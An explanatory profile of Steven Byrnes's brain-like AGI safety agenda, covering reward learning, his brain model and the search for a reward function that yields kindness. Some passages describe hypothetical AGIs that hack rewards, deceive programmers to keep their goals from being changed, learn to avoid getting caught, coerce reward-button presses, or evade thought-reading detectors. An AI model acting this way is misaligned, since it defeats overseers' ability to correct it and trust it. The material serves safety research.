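# Steven Byrnes and the development of the brain-like AGI safety agenda

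## From physics to full-time AGI safety research, 2019–2022

Steven Byrnes is a physicist in the Boston area who works on the safety of a kind of artificial intelligence that nobody has built yet. He supposes that engineers will one day work out how the human brain learns and makes decisions, or reinvent something close to it, and run a similar algorithm on computer chips. He studies what those engineers would have to write into the program to keep it from harming people. He started blogging about this as a hobby in 2019, made it his full-time work in March 2021, and has pursued it since August 2022 at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California.

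### The basic terms

Byrnes defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) more demandingly than many people do. In *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, he described it as a system that could do by itself what people and whole societies do, such as founding and running organisations or inventing science from scratch. He likened it to a new intelligent species. Brain-like AGI would use the brain's principles of learning and decision-making without copying any particular person's brain.

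Today's chatbots and agents are built on large language models (LLMs), which developers first train to predict human-written text. Byrnes places brain-like AGI in a different category, reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. LLM developers also use RL in later stages of training, but Byrnes (2026), in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, holds that LLMs still get most of their behaviour from imitating human examples.

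A board game shows how RL works. The programmer writes a short piece of code, the reward function, that gives +1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Nobody labels the good moves. Because the reward comes only at the end, the program needs some way of judging positions along the way, and in a common design, called actor-critic, it learns two things side by side. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from a position s, written V(s), which in this game is simply the chance of winning. The actor picks the moves. After each turn the program computes an error:

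δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new position. Suppose the critic's estimate of the chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after a turn. The game is still going, so r is 0 and δ is 0.2. The turn went better than expected, so the program raises its estimate for the earlier position and becomes more likely to choose that move again. A model-based version also has a model of how the game unfolds, which it can use to predict where moves lead before playing one.

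Byrnes thinks the brain runs a variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning that engineers have not yet invented. Its reward function is positive for eating when hungry and negative for stubbing a toe, for example, rather than +1 for winning a game.

A reward function is only a stand-in for what the programmer wanted. Byrnes retells the case of a graduate student who used an evolutionary algorithm, a different way of searching for high scores, to produce a player for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The winning player won by default because it requested moves so far away that the opposing program crashed. That exploit was easy to patch. Byrnes expects the technical alignment problem, which is how to build an AGI that actually has the motivations its designers intended, to be much harder, because a system that plans well in the real world could foresee the patch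 and prevent it. He does not think solving this problem would be enough, since developers might ignore the solution or lose out to competitors with more ruthless machines.

### A physicist looking for a hobby

Byrnes came to AGI safety from physics. According to the CV on his website, he studied physics and mathematics at Harvard, then did a physics PhD at Berkeley (2007–2012) on solar cells, laser physics and physical chemistry. He returned to Harvard as a postdoc in Federico Capasso's applied physics group until 2015, then spent six years at Draper, a nonprofit research and development laboratory in the Boston area. There he worked on atomic clocks, navigation algorithms and brain-computer interfaces, among other things. A representative publication from his list *Formal physics publications* is a 2019 paper with D.K. Freeman on the best frequency for transmitting power wirelessly into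 the body.

Byrnes read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in 2016, but left the problem to people who knew about AI. He took it up after finishing with his previous hobby, a blog on whether cold fusion was real, as he told Liron Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, an interview from August 2025. He had not wanted to take anyone's word on cold fusion, so he read the proponents' papers and wrote 29 posts over four years, concluding that the mainstream was right that it does not exist. In 2018 or 2019 he wanted a new subject and picked AGI safety with low expectations, thinking he might at least leave useful comments on other people's posts.

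Byrnes then heard a podcast with Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the Palm Pilot, who now runs Numenta, a company that studies the brain to build AI. Hawkins was promoting an idea that the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in the 1970s. In this view, the neocortex, the outer sheet that makes up about three quarters of the human brain, consists of some 150,000 nearly identical columns that all run the same learning algorithm. The visual cortex, on this account, handles vision because it receives visual signals. Hawkins thought he was well on the way to understanding the algorithm and saw no danger in building it.

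Byrnes doubted that Hawkins was close. But nobody in AGI safety seemed to be asking what would follow if the basic idea was right, so he began teaching himself neuroscience to find out.

### The early posts

In his 2019 write-up of the podcast, he wrote that too many people claim to have found the secret of the brain for him to put much weight on any one of them. He moved only slightly towards expecting brain-inspired AGI soon. His main thought about safety was that if an AGI's model of the world had trillions of entries, as he thought a brain's might, interpreting a single second of its thinking could take a thousand person-years.

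The write-up also left him with a puzzle, which he took up in a second post later that year. If the neocortex starts out as general-purpose learning tissue, where do universal human instincts come from? Suppose Alice gets two cookies and you get one. Your cortex represents this as a learned pattern of firing neurons, which the genes could not have specified in advance. The older circuits that produce indignation are innate but contain no concept of a cookie, so something has to connect them to that pattern. Byrnes noticed that an AI programmer has the same difficulty when trying to attach a goal to a concept somewhere inside a learned model. This parallel is the reason a safety researcher might care about the hypothalamus.

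He listed seven ways the connection could come about. Some are simple. For example, sweet-sensing taste buds can connect directly to circuits that make things feel good, and the cortex then learns that chocolate predicts sweetness. Learning about faces is more complicated. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, which directs attention to faces for long enough that the cortex can learn what they look like. Newborns find three such blobs as interesting as a face, but prefer the face a few months later. Chicks rely on a time window, becoming attached to whatever conspicuous thing moves near them soon after hatching, even a box.

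Social emotions such as guilt and gratitude fitted none of these, so he made up a mechanism and labelled it wild speculation. He proposed that a baby's cortex learns a model that predicts the baby's own emotions, then reuses it to predict other people's. In doing so, the cortex sends signals back to the innate emotional circuits, which can react to them. In much of his later research, he has tried to replace this guess with a better explanation.

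The seven mechanisms show that a uniform cortex could coexist with instincts, but not that the cortex is uniform. Byrnes read the case for uniformity in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996) and the case against it in Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate* (2002). He concluded that the theory was probably right, if it allows for regional differences in settings and some rough wiring set by genes.

A commenter reasonably objected that patches of cortex that look alike under the microscope might do quite different things, just as circuits evolved on reprogrammable chips have turned out to depend on tiny physical quirks of the hardware. Byrnes replied some months later that regions with different jobs should have come to look different over millions of years of evolution. He called this argument highly suggestive but not proof by itself, which seems fair. He also argued that a module for prediction and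 action would only work if its neighbours were modules of the same kind. Finally, he reported his own confidence that he could more or less see how the algorithm explained human intelligence, though he allowed that this might be the Dunning-Kruger effect.

In 2020 Byrnes developed the face and empathy mechanisms further, now treating them as a question of inner alignment, which is whether the goals a system learns match the reward that trained it. He described the neocortex as a learner and planner that gets its rewards from older structures beneath it, and that autumn he presented the whole scheme as a single computational framework. In 2021 he wrote posts on dopamine. Neuroscientists commonly interpret bursts of dopamine as the brain's version of the error δ in the board game. Byrnes argued that some dopamine signals instead correct particular predictions, much as a teacher supplies the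 right answer.

One of two recurring objections in these years was that humans do not maximise anything, so a human-like AI need not either. Byrnes answered in a forum comment by imagining a person who wakes up able to edit their own brain. They weaken their urge to buy things in a phone game, then strengthen the memory of a documentary that put them off pork. Each edit is sensible, but the person keeps removing motives that conflict with whichever goal they are acting on at the time, until their mixed habits have become one consistent aim. Byrnes found the argument plausible but said he was not very confident in it.

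The other objection was that the brain is far too complicated for anyone to copy soon. Byrnes replied that an engineer needs to copy only the useful function. A transistor, for example, takes three equations and 22 parameters to describe to a first approximation, but its useful function in a digital chip is to be on or off. That is a fair point about transistors, whose function we know because we designed them, but deciding which details of the cortex are incidental is a large part of the problem.

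In *Book review*, his 2021 review of Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains*, Byrnes credited Hawkins with starting "an all-consuming hobby, and more recently a new job". Byrnes has replaced most of his vocabulary from the hobby years. He now writes "learning from scratch" instead of "blank slate", which gave people the wrong idea, and he replaced "neocortex" and "subcortex" with "Learning Subsystem" and "Steering Subsystem". He also added a correction to his 2019 post on instincts, saying that he should have written hypothalamus and brainstem wherever it mentions the amygdala.

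### Why forums

Byrnes published nearly all of this on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites used by much of the AGI safety field. He chose them partly because he could take part despite having a full-time job, young children and credentials in another subject, and he got detailed feedback from the start. He has since considered journals several times and decided against them each time. He says the long comment threads have helped his thinking more than discussion anywhere else online, and he compares them to the thousands of letters that Darwin and Einstein wrote.

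The arrangement has drawbacks. A commenter can object, as the one with the chips did, but cannot delay publication until the author addresses the objection. The people who use an AI safety forum are also not a random sample of neuroscientists. Some readers told him they wanted to cite his work but could not put forum posts in a bibliography.

### The grant and Astera

Byrnes's hobby became a full-time job when Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, gave him a one-year grant through a donor lottery run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In a donor lottery, people pay into a common pot, and a random draw, weighted by how much each person put in, picks one of them to decide where all the money goes. On average, each donor directs as much as they gave, but only the winner has to spend time finding a good use for the money. Byrnes announced the grant on LessWrong without stating the amount.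 He planned to immerse himself in current thinking about the brain's algorithms and apply what he learned to AGI safety.

His second backer was Jed McCaleb, a technology entrepreneur who founded Astera in 2020 and offered Byrnes a place there in August 2022. Byrnes is now a Research Fellow and works remotely from Boston, mostly on reading and research he chooses himself. The role suits him. He told Shapira that he hates both management and hands-on work and is bad at them, but that he has enjoyed arguing patiently about technical points online since his days as a Wikipedia editor.

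Astera also pays people to build brain-inspired AGI. According to Astera, its AGI program, Obelisk, dates from the institute's founding. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) put the commitment at more than $1 billion over the coming decade. George, the new head of AI, once worked at Hawkins's Numenta. McCaleb argues that nearly everyone else is scaling up one architecture whose safety problems remain unsolved, and that designs drawn from biology may be more efficient and easier to align. Astera has safety projects too. According to its *AI Safety*, the largest is Simplex, a group developing a theory of how networks organise information internally.

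Byrnes has criticized this kind of work in general terms. He wrote in July 2026 that if someone is making RL and search systems more powerful now, "then I think that's bad", and that they should be finding out whether such systems can be used safely. Astera's research list includes long-range planning and learning from sparse rewards, which both fit his description. He has also said that he would much prefer AGI to come later, and on the Future of Life Institute podcast he declined to explain what he thinks LLMs lack, in case he was right and someone used the idea.

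His own research is open to the same objection, since a better account of the brain could help people build brain-like AGI. He answers that he studies the brain's reward function, while capability depends on how the brain learns. He argues that high-functioning sociopaths lack normal social instincts and can still be extremely competent, so explaining those instincts should not make AI much smarter. He allows for exceptions, such as curiosity, and said at the end of 2022 that he would withhold any findings that seemed likely to speed up AGI.

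Byrnes's review of 2022 describes how he spent the year. Until May he did almost nothing except write a series of fifteen posts, which had begun in late 2021 as a background section for a technical post. Over the summer there was COVID in his family, and he took a holiday, went to two conferences and changed jobs. For the rest of the year, he spent roughly 45 per cent of his time on his main project, 45 per cent on other research and 10 per cent on outreach, which he finds stressful. The main project was to work out which innate circuits produce human social instincts. The work so far had been almost entirely reading about the hypothalamus and nearby brain regions, and he wrote that he still didn't know how the instincts work.

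## The 2022 series "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" and its revisions

Byrnes used Barnes's grant to write *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, still the fullest statement of his agenda. He published the fifteen posts roughly weekly from January to May 2022, for readers with no background in AI or neuroscience. Posts 2 to 7 present his view of how the brain works, and posts 8 to 15 apply it to AGI safety, ending with a list of open questions.

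### The two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a part has to learn before it is useful. At first, the signals from the Learning Subsystem help the animal no more often than chance would. He currently estimates that this subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain. The cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath it, make up about 80 per cent, and the cerebellum, at the back of the head, about 10. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It contains the reward function and many innate reactions. In mice, for instance, one brainstem circuit detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run.

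Byrnes still had to explain how innate circuits connect to learned concepts, a puzzle from 2019. His solution begins with a circuit he calls a short-term predictor. For example, a tone might come just before a puff of air hits your eye and triggers an innate blink. The predictor treats the blink signal as the correct output and strengthens its response to whatever the cortex was representing a fraction of a second earlier. After enough repetitions, it responds to the tone, and you blink before the puff arrives.

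Planning requires predictions that reach further ahead. In Byrnes's model, the Steering Subsystem corrects a predictor when it receives direct information about an event, such as a pain signal. Otherwise, it uses the predictor's latest prediction as the target, so the predictor learns to predict now what it will predict a moment later. A prediction can therefore spread backwards, one step at a time, from an event to its early signs. The critic in the board game learned in much the same way, by moving V(s) towards V(s′).

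In the sixth post, *Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes assembles these parts into a loop. The cortex generates a thought, which may be a plan, a memory or an action you are about to take. Predictors that he calls Thought Assessors then predict what the thought will lead to. One predicts its valence, meaning how good or bad it is overall, and others predict specific reactions, such as salivating. The Steering Subsystem uses these predictions and its own information about the body to evaluate the thought. If the evaluation is positive, the thought persists and you act on it. If it is negative, you drop the thought and have another. For example, on a cold morning you might drop the thought of getting out of bed but act on the thought of getting up for coffee.

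### The salt-starved rats

An experiment with rats shows why the Steering Subsystem needs to make the final decision. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) used rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever slid into the cage, and then a tube squirted intensely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats hated it and learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then injected them with drugs that produce a severe salt deficiency and showed them the lever again, this time without the salt water. The rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it, although salt that strong had always tasted disgusting to them.

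The board-game critic could not do this. Suppose each squirt gives a reward of −1. After enough trials, the critic's value for the lever is also about −1. The injection may raise the reward for salt to +1, but the critic can learn this only after the rat tastes some, so at the first test the rat should still back away. Adding a model of the world is not enough. The model can predict that salt follows the lever, but the rat has never been salt-deprived and has had no chance to learn that salt is now good.

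Byrnes's explanation is that the Learning Subsystem only has to predict the taste. The lever makes the rat think of salt, and a Thought Assessor signals that salt is coming. The Steering Subsystem, which monitors the body's sodium, has an innate rule that expected salt is bad normally and good when sodium is low. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a later rat study, supports part of this account. Dopamine neuron activity fell below baseline when well-nourished rats tasted salt, but after sodium depletion the neurons responded to salt more strongly than they had to sugar in earlier work. This shows a reversal in the value of the taste itself, which is simpler than a reversal in the value of a cue.

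*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* offers another explanation of the cue, treating its pull as a learned value that the animal's current bodily state adjusts immediately. A negative value stays negative when multiplied by a positive number, so for salt the adjustment has to add something. If it can, the rat needs no separate prediction of a salty taste. The experiment is strong evidence against a critic that only stores past values, but it does not show that Byrnes has the right replacement, or that a rat's cortex learns from scratch. Salt may also be a special case, since the researchers in the sodium study knew of no other food that switches between punishment and reward depending on the state of the body.

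Byrnes first wrote about the experiment in 2020, in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, which he now labels as deprecated because of its "mistakes and confusions". Its replacement, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), also deals with an apparently contradictory finding called incentive learning, in which an animal has to experience a food in its new bodily state before it changes its behaviour towards a cue or lever for that food. Byrnes lists factors that might decide whether an animal needs this experience. These factors make the theory more complete, but each result supports it less because it can accommodate both.

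### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

In the second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes compares the cortex to a neural network that starts with random weights. The genome supplies the learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, but the network outputs garbage until it has learned something. Learning from scratch can even produce behaviour that most people would call innate. A bird might hatch with an inborn sense of what a good song sounds like but no idea how to sing one, then learn to sing it by trial and error.

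One line of evidence comes from newborns. If Byrnes is right, anything useful they do without having learned it must come from the brainstem or hypothalamus. He cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control a newborn's movements and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. He also acknowledges that studies of newborns are hard to use as evidence. For example, newborns stick out their tongues when an adult does, and two respected books state as fact that this is imitation, but they also do it in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

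His most distinctive argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations so that the next stage can pick out the useful ones. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half the neurons in the brain. Byrnes doubts that a genome of under a gigabyte could specify each connection, and genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of similar cells. If the fine wiring is random, what each input to the next stage represents isn't fixed in advance, so that stage has to learn. The argument is good for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex, where Byrnes finds such cells in many areas but not all.

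He also relies on the uniformity of the cortex, as he did in 2019, and now adds that its three-layered and six-layered parts change gradually into one another. He argues that the parts could blend usefully if they run one algorithm with different settings, but not if they run two unrelated algorithms.

Most of Byrnes's confidence in the hypothesis comes from years of assuming it while trying to explain facts about the brain and behaviour. He says he keeps finding satisfying explanations where a false assumption should have led to dead ends. That gives him a reason to keep going, but it should persuade other people less, because he chose the facts and judged the explanations himself.

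Byrnes is unsure how many neuroscientists agree with him, since few have considered the question in this form. He names Randall O'Reilly, who endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch in an interview, and thinks Hawkins and George would probably endorse it too. The closest match to his view that he has found is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, a 2017 book by George Ellis and Mark Solms. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a neuroscience researcher has since praised Byrnes's two-part division as a remarkable synthesis.

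Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, by contrast, think that evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. A related idea, "evolutionary pretraining", is that the cortex is a learning system that evolution has already partly trained. A foal that walks within an hour of birth seems to fit this idea. Byrnes replies that the foal may be using the brainstem, which has its own circuits for vision and movement. He complains that *A critique of pure learning*, Tony Zador's 2019 paper on innateness, never considers that the cortex and the brainstem might differ in this respect. His reply shows that innate behaviour is compatible with an untrained cortex, but it does not explain why evolution would leave the cortex untrained.

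A commenter on the second post, who knew the literature on brain development, made that objection in detail. The commenter asked why evolution would not give the visual cortex a head start in detecting edges, which have been around for as long as eyes have. The commenter cited experiments on animals whose eyelids had been sutured shut before they saw anything. Neurons in their visual cortex still responded selectively to lines at particular angles. The commenter added that the connections between cortical layers are not random, and asked at what point a growing brain counts as "initialised".

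Byrnes answered that a network's architecture can favour certain patterns without already containing them. Image-recognition networks, for example, are commonly built to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but they still have to learn which ones matter. He also notes in the post that the retina produces waves of activity before birth, which the cortex might use as practice data. That could explain the results from the sutured animals, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because almost anything useful in a newborn's cortex could have been learned in the womb. Finding normal selectivity in animals that had neither seen anything nor had retinal waves would count against the hypothesis.

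Byrnes and the commenter ended up closer to agreement than they began. The commenter accepted that a program that learned from scratch might end up working much as the brain does, and doubted that whatever evolution put in the cortex was strictly necessary. This may be the more important point for AGI safety. Byrnes's concern that programmers could not easily attach a goal to a learned concept, such as curing Alzheimer's, would still apply if the human visual cortex had a modest head start.

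### Why misalignment would be the default

Byrnes's case that brain-like AGI would be dangerous by default rests on four premises:

1. All human desires, including compassion and a sense of justice, come directly or indirectly from the brain's reward function.
2. People who build a brain-like AGI will have to write a reward function for it.
3. Nobody knows one that would make the AGI care about people.
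4. The usual way of fixing a badly behaved AI stops working once the AI can plan around it.

The second premise is close to true by definition, since Byrnes is discussing AI that works the way he thinks the brain does. He supports the third in the tenth post, *The technical alignment problem*, with Goodhart's law, the observation that pursuing a measure of what you want can sacrifice what you actually want. One example is the tic-tac-toe player that won by crashing its opponent. Having a person press a reward button whenever the AGI behaves well does not solve the problem, because a capable AGI could force the person to press it.

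A smart AGI could understand what its programmers meant and still not be motivated to do it. Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive with proof that they created us and intended us to eat our children. We would understand their intention but fight them anyway.

The fourth premise explains why reinforcement learning can go well now and badly later. Today, researchers train an agent and see what it does. If they dislike the result, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For example, when an agent in a boat-racing game scored points by spinning in circles while on fire, they could add rewards for following the course.

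Suppose an AGI wants to cure cancer and sees that its programmer is about to change its goals. It considers letting her, but its Thought Assessors predict that this would make a cure less likely, so it drops the idea. It then considers tricking her into leaving its goals alone, and this thought gets a good score. Nobody gave the AGI a desire to deceive or to survive, but deception and survival are useful for many goals, a pattern that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Byrnes thinks this pattern applies to AIs that care about how the world turns out, and that an AI without such preferences would be safe but get little done.

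An AGI that was only moderately good at deception might try it too early and get caught, warning its developers. Byrnes would worry about what they did next. If they punish the lies they catch, the AGI may learn either not to lie or not to get caught, since both fit the rewards equally well. It might also wait until it was fairly sure of success, as people planning a coup do. This suggests that a warning would be of limited use to developers who had no better remedy, though it doesn't show that the first serious attempt would succeed. In the first post, *What's the problem*, Byrnes argues for preparing a remedy in advance by pointing out that Enrico Fermi devised control rods before he started building the first nuclear reactor.

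The first premise has the least direct evidence. Byrnes argues that MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, would act randomly forever if its reward were always zero, and would not start fighting for justice. He also points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that drive parenting and sociability, and expects to find the same in humans. The MuZero example shows that an agent needs some reward, but not that kindness needs a reward of its own. Perhaps people learn to be kind because it brings them food, safety and company, in which case programmers might need only to give an AI a simple reward and a good upbringing.

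Byrnes replies that the effects of upbringing fade. Children leave home and often settle into whatever habits suit them, and a brain-like AGI would also keep learning after it left its training environment. If it had learned kindness as a means to something else, the kindness would last only while it served that goal, and a sufficiently powerful AGI might need nothing from people. This seems right, so lasting concern for others probably needs some support in the reward function. It is much less clear how specific that support must be. Rodent parenting circuits are only indirect evidence about a human sense of justice, and if a few general drives account for most of people's concern for others, the programmers' task is easier than copying a long list of instincts.

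### Revisions since 2022

Byrnes has kept editing the series and logs the changes at the foot of each post. In July 2024 he reduced his estimate of how much of the brain learns from scratch from 96 per cent to "more than 90". He had decided that parts of the pallidum, a region deep in the forebrain, were an extension of the brainstem, and that the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, did too many other things to include. In 2025 Ash Dorsey turned the posts into a 225-page preprint, which is easier to cite.

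The largest update came on 23 January 2026, when Byrnes announced a *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He had met people who thought that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, would make brain-like AGI safe, so he added a section explaining why he disagrees. He argues that some learned knowledge may be impossible to describe, such as the many small habits of a charismatic salesperson. The AGI's knowledge would also contain millions of entries, which would keep changing as it learned. A developer who kept pausing to check them would lose to one who did not. Automated tools could help with the number of entries, but less with the competitive pressure. Byrnes still supports interpretability research as one part of a plan.

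Another new section asks whether LLMs have solved Goodhart's law. In early 2022, Byrnes hardly needed to defend the law, because everyone in AI had seen programs exploit badly written goals. Since then, people have become used to AI assistants that usually do what the user means. A coding agent asked to remove the memory leaks from a file, for example, will not normally delete all the code. Byrnes does not think the problem is fully solved even for LLMs, but his main answer is that their good behaviour comes from imitating people, so it is weak evidence about how an AGI that learns as the brain does would behave.

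The 2026 version also defines alignment more carefully. Byrnes added the word "technical" to the title of the tenth post, originally *The alignment problem*, and now stresses near the beginning that his definition covers any motivation the designers choose, even if all they want is a better solar cell. His central thesis is unchanged, and he still admits that he has no solution. He added an eighth research program, the design of reward functions, to the list of those he would like people to pursue, and gave it four stars out of five for priority.

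## From human social instincts to reward function design, 2022–2026

Since at least 2022, Byrnes has had two ideas for how one might solve the technical alignment problem. Plan Type 1, or "controlled AGI", is to plant chosen desires directly in what the AGI has learned. Plan Type 2, or "social-instinct AGI", is to write a reward function modelled on the innate drives behind human compassion and norm-following, and let the AGI develop its own desires from that. He thinks both have severe problems, but he has no third idea. Most of his research since the introductory series has supported Plan Type 2.

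### The two plans

Plan Type 1 starts with an AGI that already knows a good deal about the world, perhaps from videos and books. Its model of the world includes a pattern of activity that represents human flourishing. The programmers show the AGI material on that subject, record which pattern becomes active, and edit the critic to assign that pattern a high value. Any plan that makes the AGI think of people flourishing should then appeal to it. Byrnes described the procedure in a 2023 post and claimed only "mediocre alignment" for it in the title.

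His main objection is that the AGI would keep learning after the edit. If it worked out how to copy a human mind onto a computer, nobody knows whether it would count the copy as flourishing, because the original pattern came from examples of ordinary life. Byrnes is also uneasy about how alien the design is. No animal or person has ever had motivations of this kind, so there is no experience to draw on when guessing how they might go wrong.

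Humans are a precedent for Plan Type 2, since they have social instincts and at least a few of them turn out wise and kind. Byrnes argues that if people can do things that lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can too, and if people can't, we are doomed whatever we build. This is hard to dispute, mainly because "sufficiently human-like" could include any trait that matters. An AGI would not grow up in a human body or family, and it might think far faster than anyone around it. At the end of 2025, his biggest concern about the plan was that social instincts might only work well in an agent that runs at human speed, in a human society, with some balance of power. The agent might need those conditions for as long as it runs, and he doubts anyone could provide them.

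### Valence and self-models

Byrnes had to work out what human social instincts are before he could copy the useful parts. The *Valence* series (2023) is about the signal that determines whether a thought persists. In his account, concepts acquire valence through experience and pass it on to the thoughts that contain them. If you admire a friend, the thought of her has positive valence, and some of that valence can spread to her hobbies. This is one way people come to want things that no innate drive specifies.

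*Intuitive Self-Models* (2024) is about how a brain comes to have a concept of itself. The cortex learns to predict whatever it observes, including some of its own activity, so it develops a model of a mind, with an inner self that seems to make the decisions. Much of the series has little to do with AGI, but a theory of pride needs some such account, because a person must have a self-image to take pride in it.

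In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2024, Byrnes reported a great deal of progress on his main project, reverse-engineering human social instincts. The progress was a proposed mechanism, the compassion/spite circuit, which he published that year in *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch*.

### The compassion/spite circuit

The circuit is meant to solve the puzzle that Byrnes had been stuck on since 2019. The hypothalamus supplies the reward but has no concept of a friend or a toothache, so it was unclear how it could reward you for thinking that your friend Zoe's toothache is getting better.

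Byrnes begins with innate detectors for other people, which respond to things like faces, voices, a human gait and soft touch. They fire when Zoe is in the room. A Thought Assessor can learn to predict that signal from whatever the cortex is representing, as in the example of the blink and the tone. It then responds when you merely think of Zoe, which gives the Steering Subsystem a sign that you are thinking about a person.

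It also needs a sign of what the person is feeling. You have felt pain, so your cortex has a concept of it, and other Thought Assessors have learned to connect that concept with your body's reactions. You use the same concept to understand the pain in Zoe's tooth, so thinking about her pain produces a brief, faint version of the signals that go with your own. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation.

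The Steering Subsystem now has one signal indicating that you are thinking about a person and another indicating pain, and it can use both without understanding either concept. An innate friend-or-enemy setting determines the sign of the reward. If Zoe is a friend, her pain gives you negative reward and her relief gives you positive reward; if she is an enemy, the signs are reversed. How much you want her approval also depends on how much physiological arousal you feel when you think about her, which may be why praise from an idol matters more than praise from a stranger.

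The evidence is strongest for the first part of this account, which fits both newborns' interest in face-like patterns and the social cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus. But a circuit that makes a mouse seek company need not respond to what another mouse feels. The steps that matter most for compassion are conjecture. In these, the brain interprets another person's feelings through its own, then sets the reward depending on whether the two people are friends. Byrnes calls the circuit putative. He inferred it from what would work, given his assumptions about the cortex, and did not trace it in a brain.

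The second step also has a difficulty, because a predictor that learns from your own body should eventually learn that Zoe's toothache never hurts you and stop responding to it. For sympathy to last, something has to limit this learning without preventing useful learning. Byrnes faced a similar problem in 2025, when he turned to what an AGI should learn from its rewards.

### Four rewards

In the 2025 posts *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2*, Byrnes divided the circuit's output into four rewards. The same circuitry has different effects depending on whether the other person is thinking about you.

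| | The other person has feelings about anything | The other person has feelings about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend or idol** | Sympathy Reward: you are pleased that a friend's toothache has gone | Approval Reward: you enjoy seeing that a friend is impressed by your cooking |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you are pleased that a rival has missed his train | Provocation Reward: you enjoy annoying him |

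Sympathy Reward can also lead people away from compassion. Thinking about a friend's suffering feels bad, which gives people an incentive to stop thinking about it, or to stop seeing the sufferer as someone whose feelings count. Byrnes uses this to explain some dehumanisation. The innate detectors allow for it because they settle only the easy cases, such as family members and bacteria, and not the ones in between, such as flies, which some people care about and others don't. He also speculates that adults in the ancient Near East once responded to realistic statues as if they were alive, which would help explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols.

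Approval Reward has the more complicated effects. At first, a child enjoys the approval of people who are present. Later, the child also enjoys just imagining their approval, and grows into an adult with a self-image to live up to. According to Byrnes, this reward leads people to feel pride, seek status, respect other people's preferences and internalise social norms.

Some writers, including Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, go further and explain much of human behaviour as status-seeking. In *I don't think that theory explains quite as much as those people think it does*, Byrnes replies that genes could not make people want status specifically, because no innate circuit could pick out such a narrow concept. In his own theory, the genome only has to specify a cruder mechanism, from which a desire for status can develop. This is an advantage, though it depends on his assumption that the cortex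 learns from scratch.

### From neuroscience to reward functions

Byrnes planned to spend 2025 applying these ideas to AGI. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of that year, he compared his 2024 work to zipping down a street and his 2025 work to wading through waist-deep mud. Neuroscientists have already done thousands of experiments that bear on his questions about the brain, but nobody can experiment on a brain-like AGI because none exists.

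This work led Byrnes to argue that "behaviorist" reward functions, his term for those that depend only on what the agent does and what happens as a result, lead to scheming. Most reward functions in RL are of this kind. If programmers punish only the lies they catch, a lie that fools them goes unpunished and may even earn a reward by making the work look better. The AGI's experience then fits the rule "don't get caught" better than the rule "don't lie", and a more capable AGI will find more lies it can get away with.

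The compassion/spite circuit instead responds to what you are thinking, so you can feel bad about Zoe's toothache even when nobody is watching and there is nothing you could do. A reward function of this kind does not require catching the AGI misbehaving, but it must read the AGI's thoughts correctly. An AGI might learn to think in ways that the reading misses, much as people avoid thinking about suffering.

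*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, also from 2025, was about how long rewards should keep shaping what the AGI wants. In one example, a detector labels the AGI's thoughts as honest or dishonest, and Thought Assessors learn from the labels. If they keep learning forever, the AGI will eventually reach situations where the detector is wrong, and it will learn the mistakes. If the programmers stop this learning after a year, the AGI's understanding of the world will still keep changing, until the old lessons no longer mean what they used to. Plan Type 2 leans towards the first option and Plan Type 1 towards the second, so Byrnes now sees them as points on a spectrum, though he wrote that he didn't much like any of it.

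He had privately associated stopping the updates with kindness, as though an AGI would be less ruthless if its rewards stopped shaping it. He has since given up that idea, and now thinks that stopping the updates produces something more like a phobia, in which someone who was once bitten avoids every dog and never finds out that most are friendly. He thinks kindness has to come from aiming the reward at the right thing, such as the belief that others are happy.

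Byrnes ended the year by calling for a field of reward function design. He wants the researchers who build brain-like AGI to have a literature on which reward function to use when trial and error stops working. He doubts that commercial pressure will lead companies to produce one, because simpler rewards will be good enough to make money while the AGI is still weak enough to control. He included a glossary of terms, most of which he had coined that year.

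### Would it work in an AGI?

Byrnes published nineteen posts between January and August 2026, on subjects ranging from LLM training to whether ultraviolet light causes cancer. The most important for Plan Type 2 is *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a long July post based on four months' work on what an AGI with these rewards would do. He assumes a scenario in which one group already has a powerful and ruthless brain-like AGI, others will have one within a year or two, attempts to halt development have failed, and the group asks him what reward function to use.

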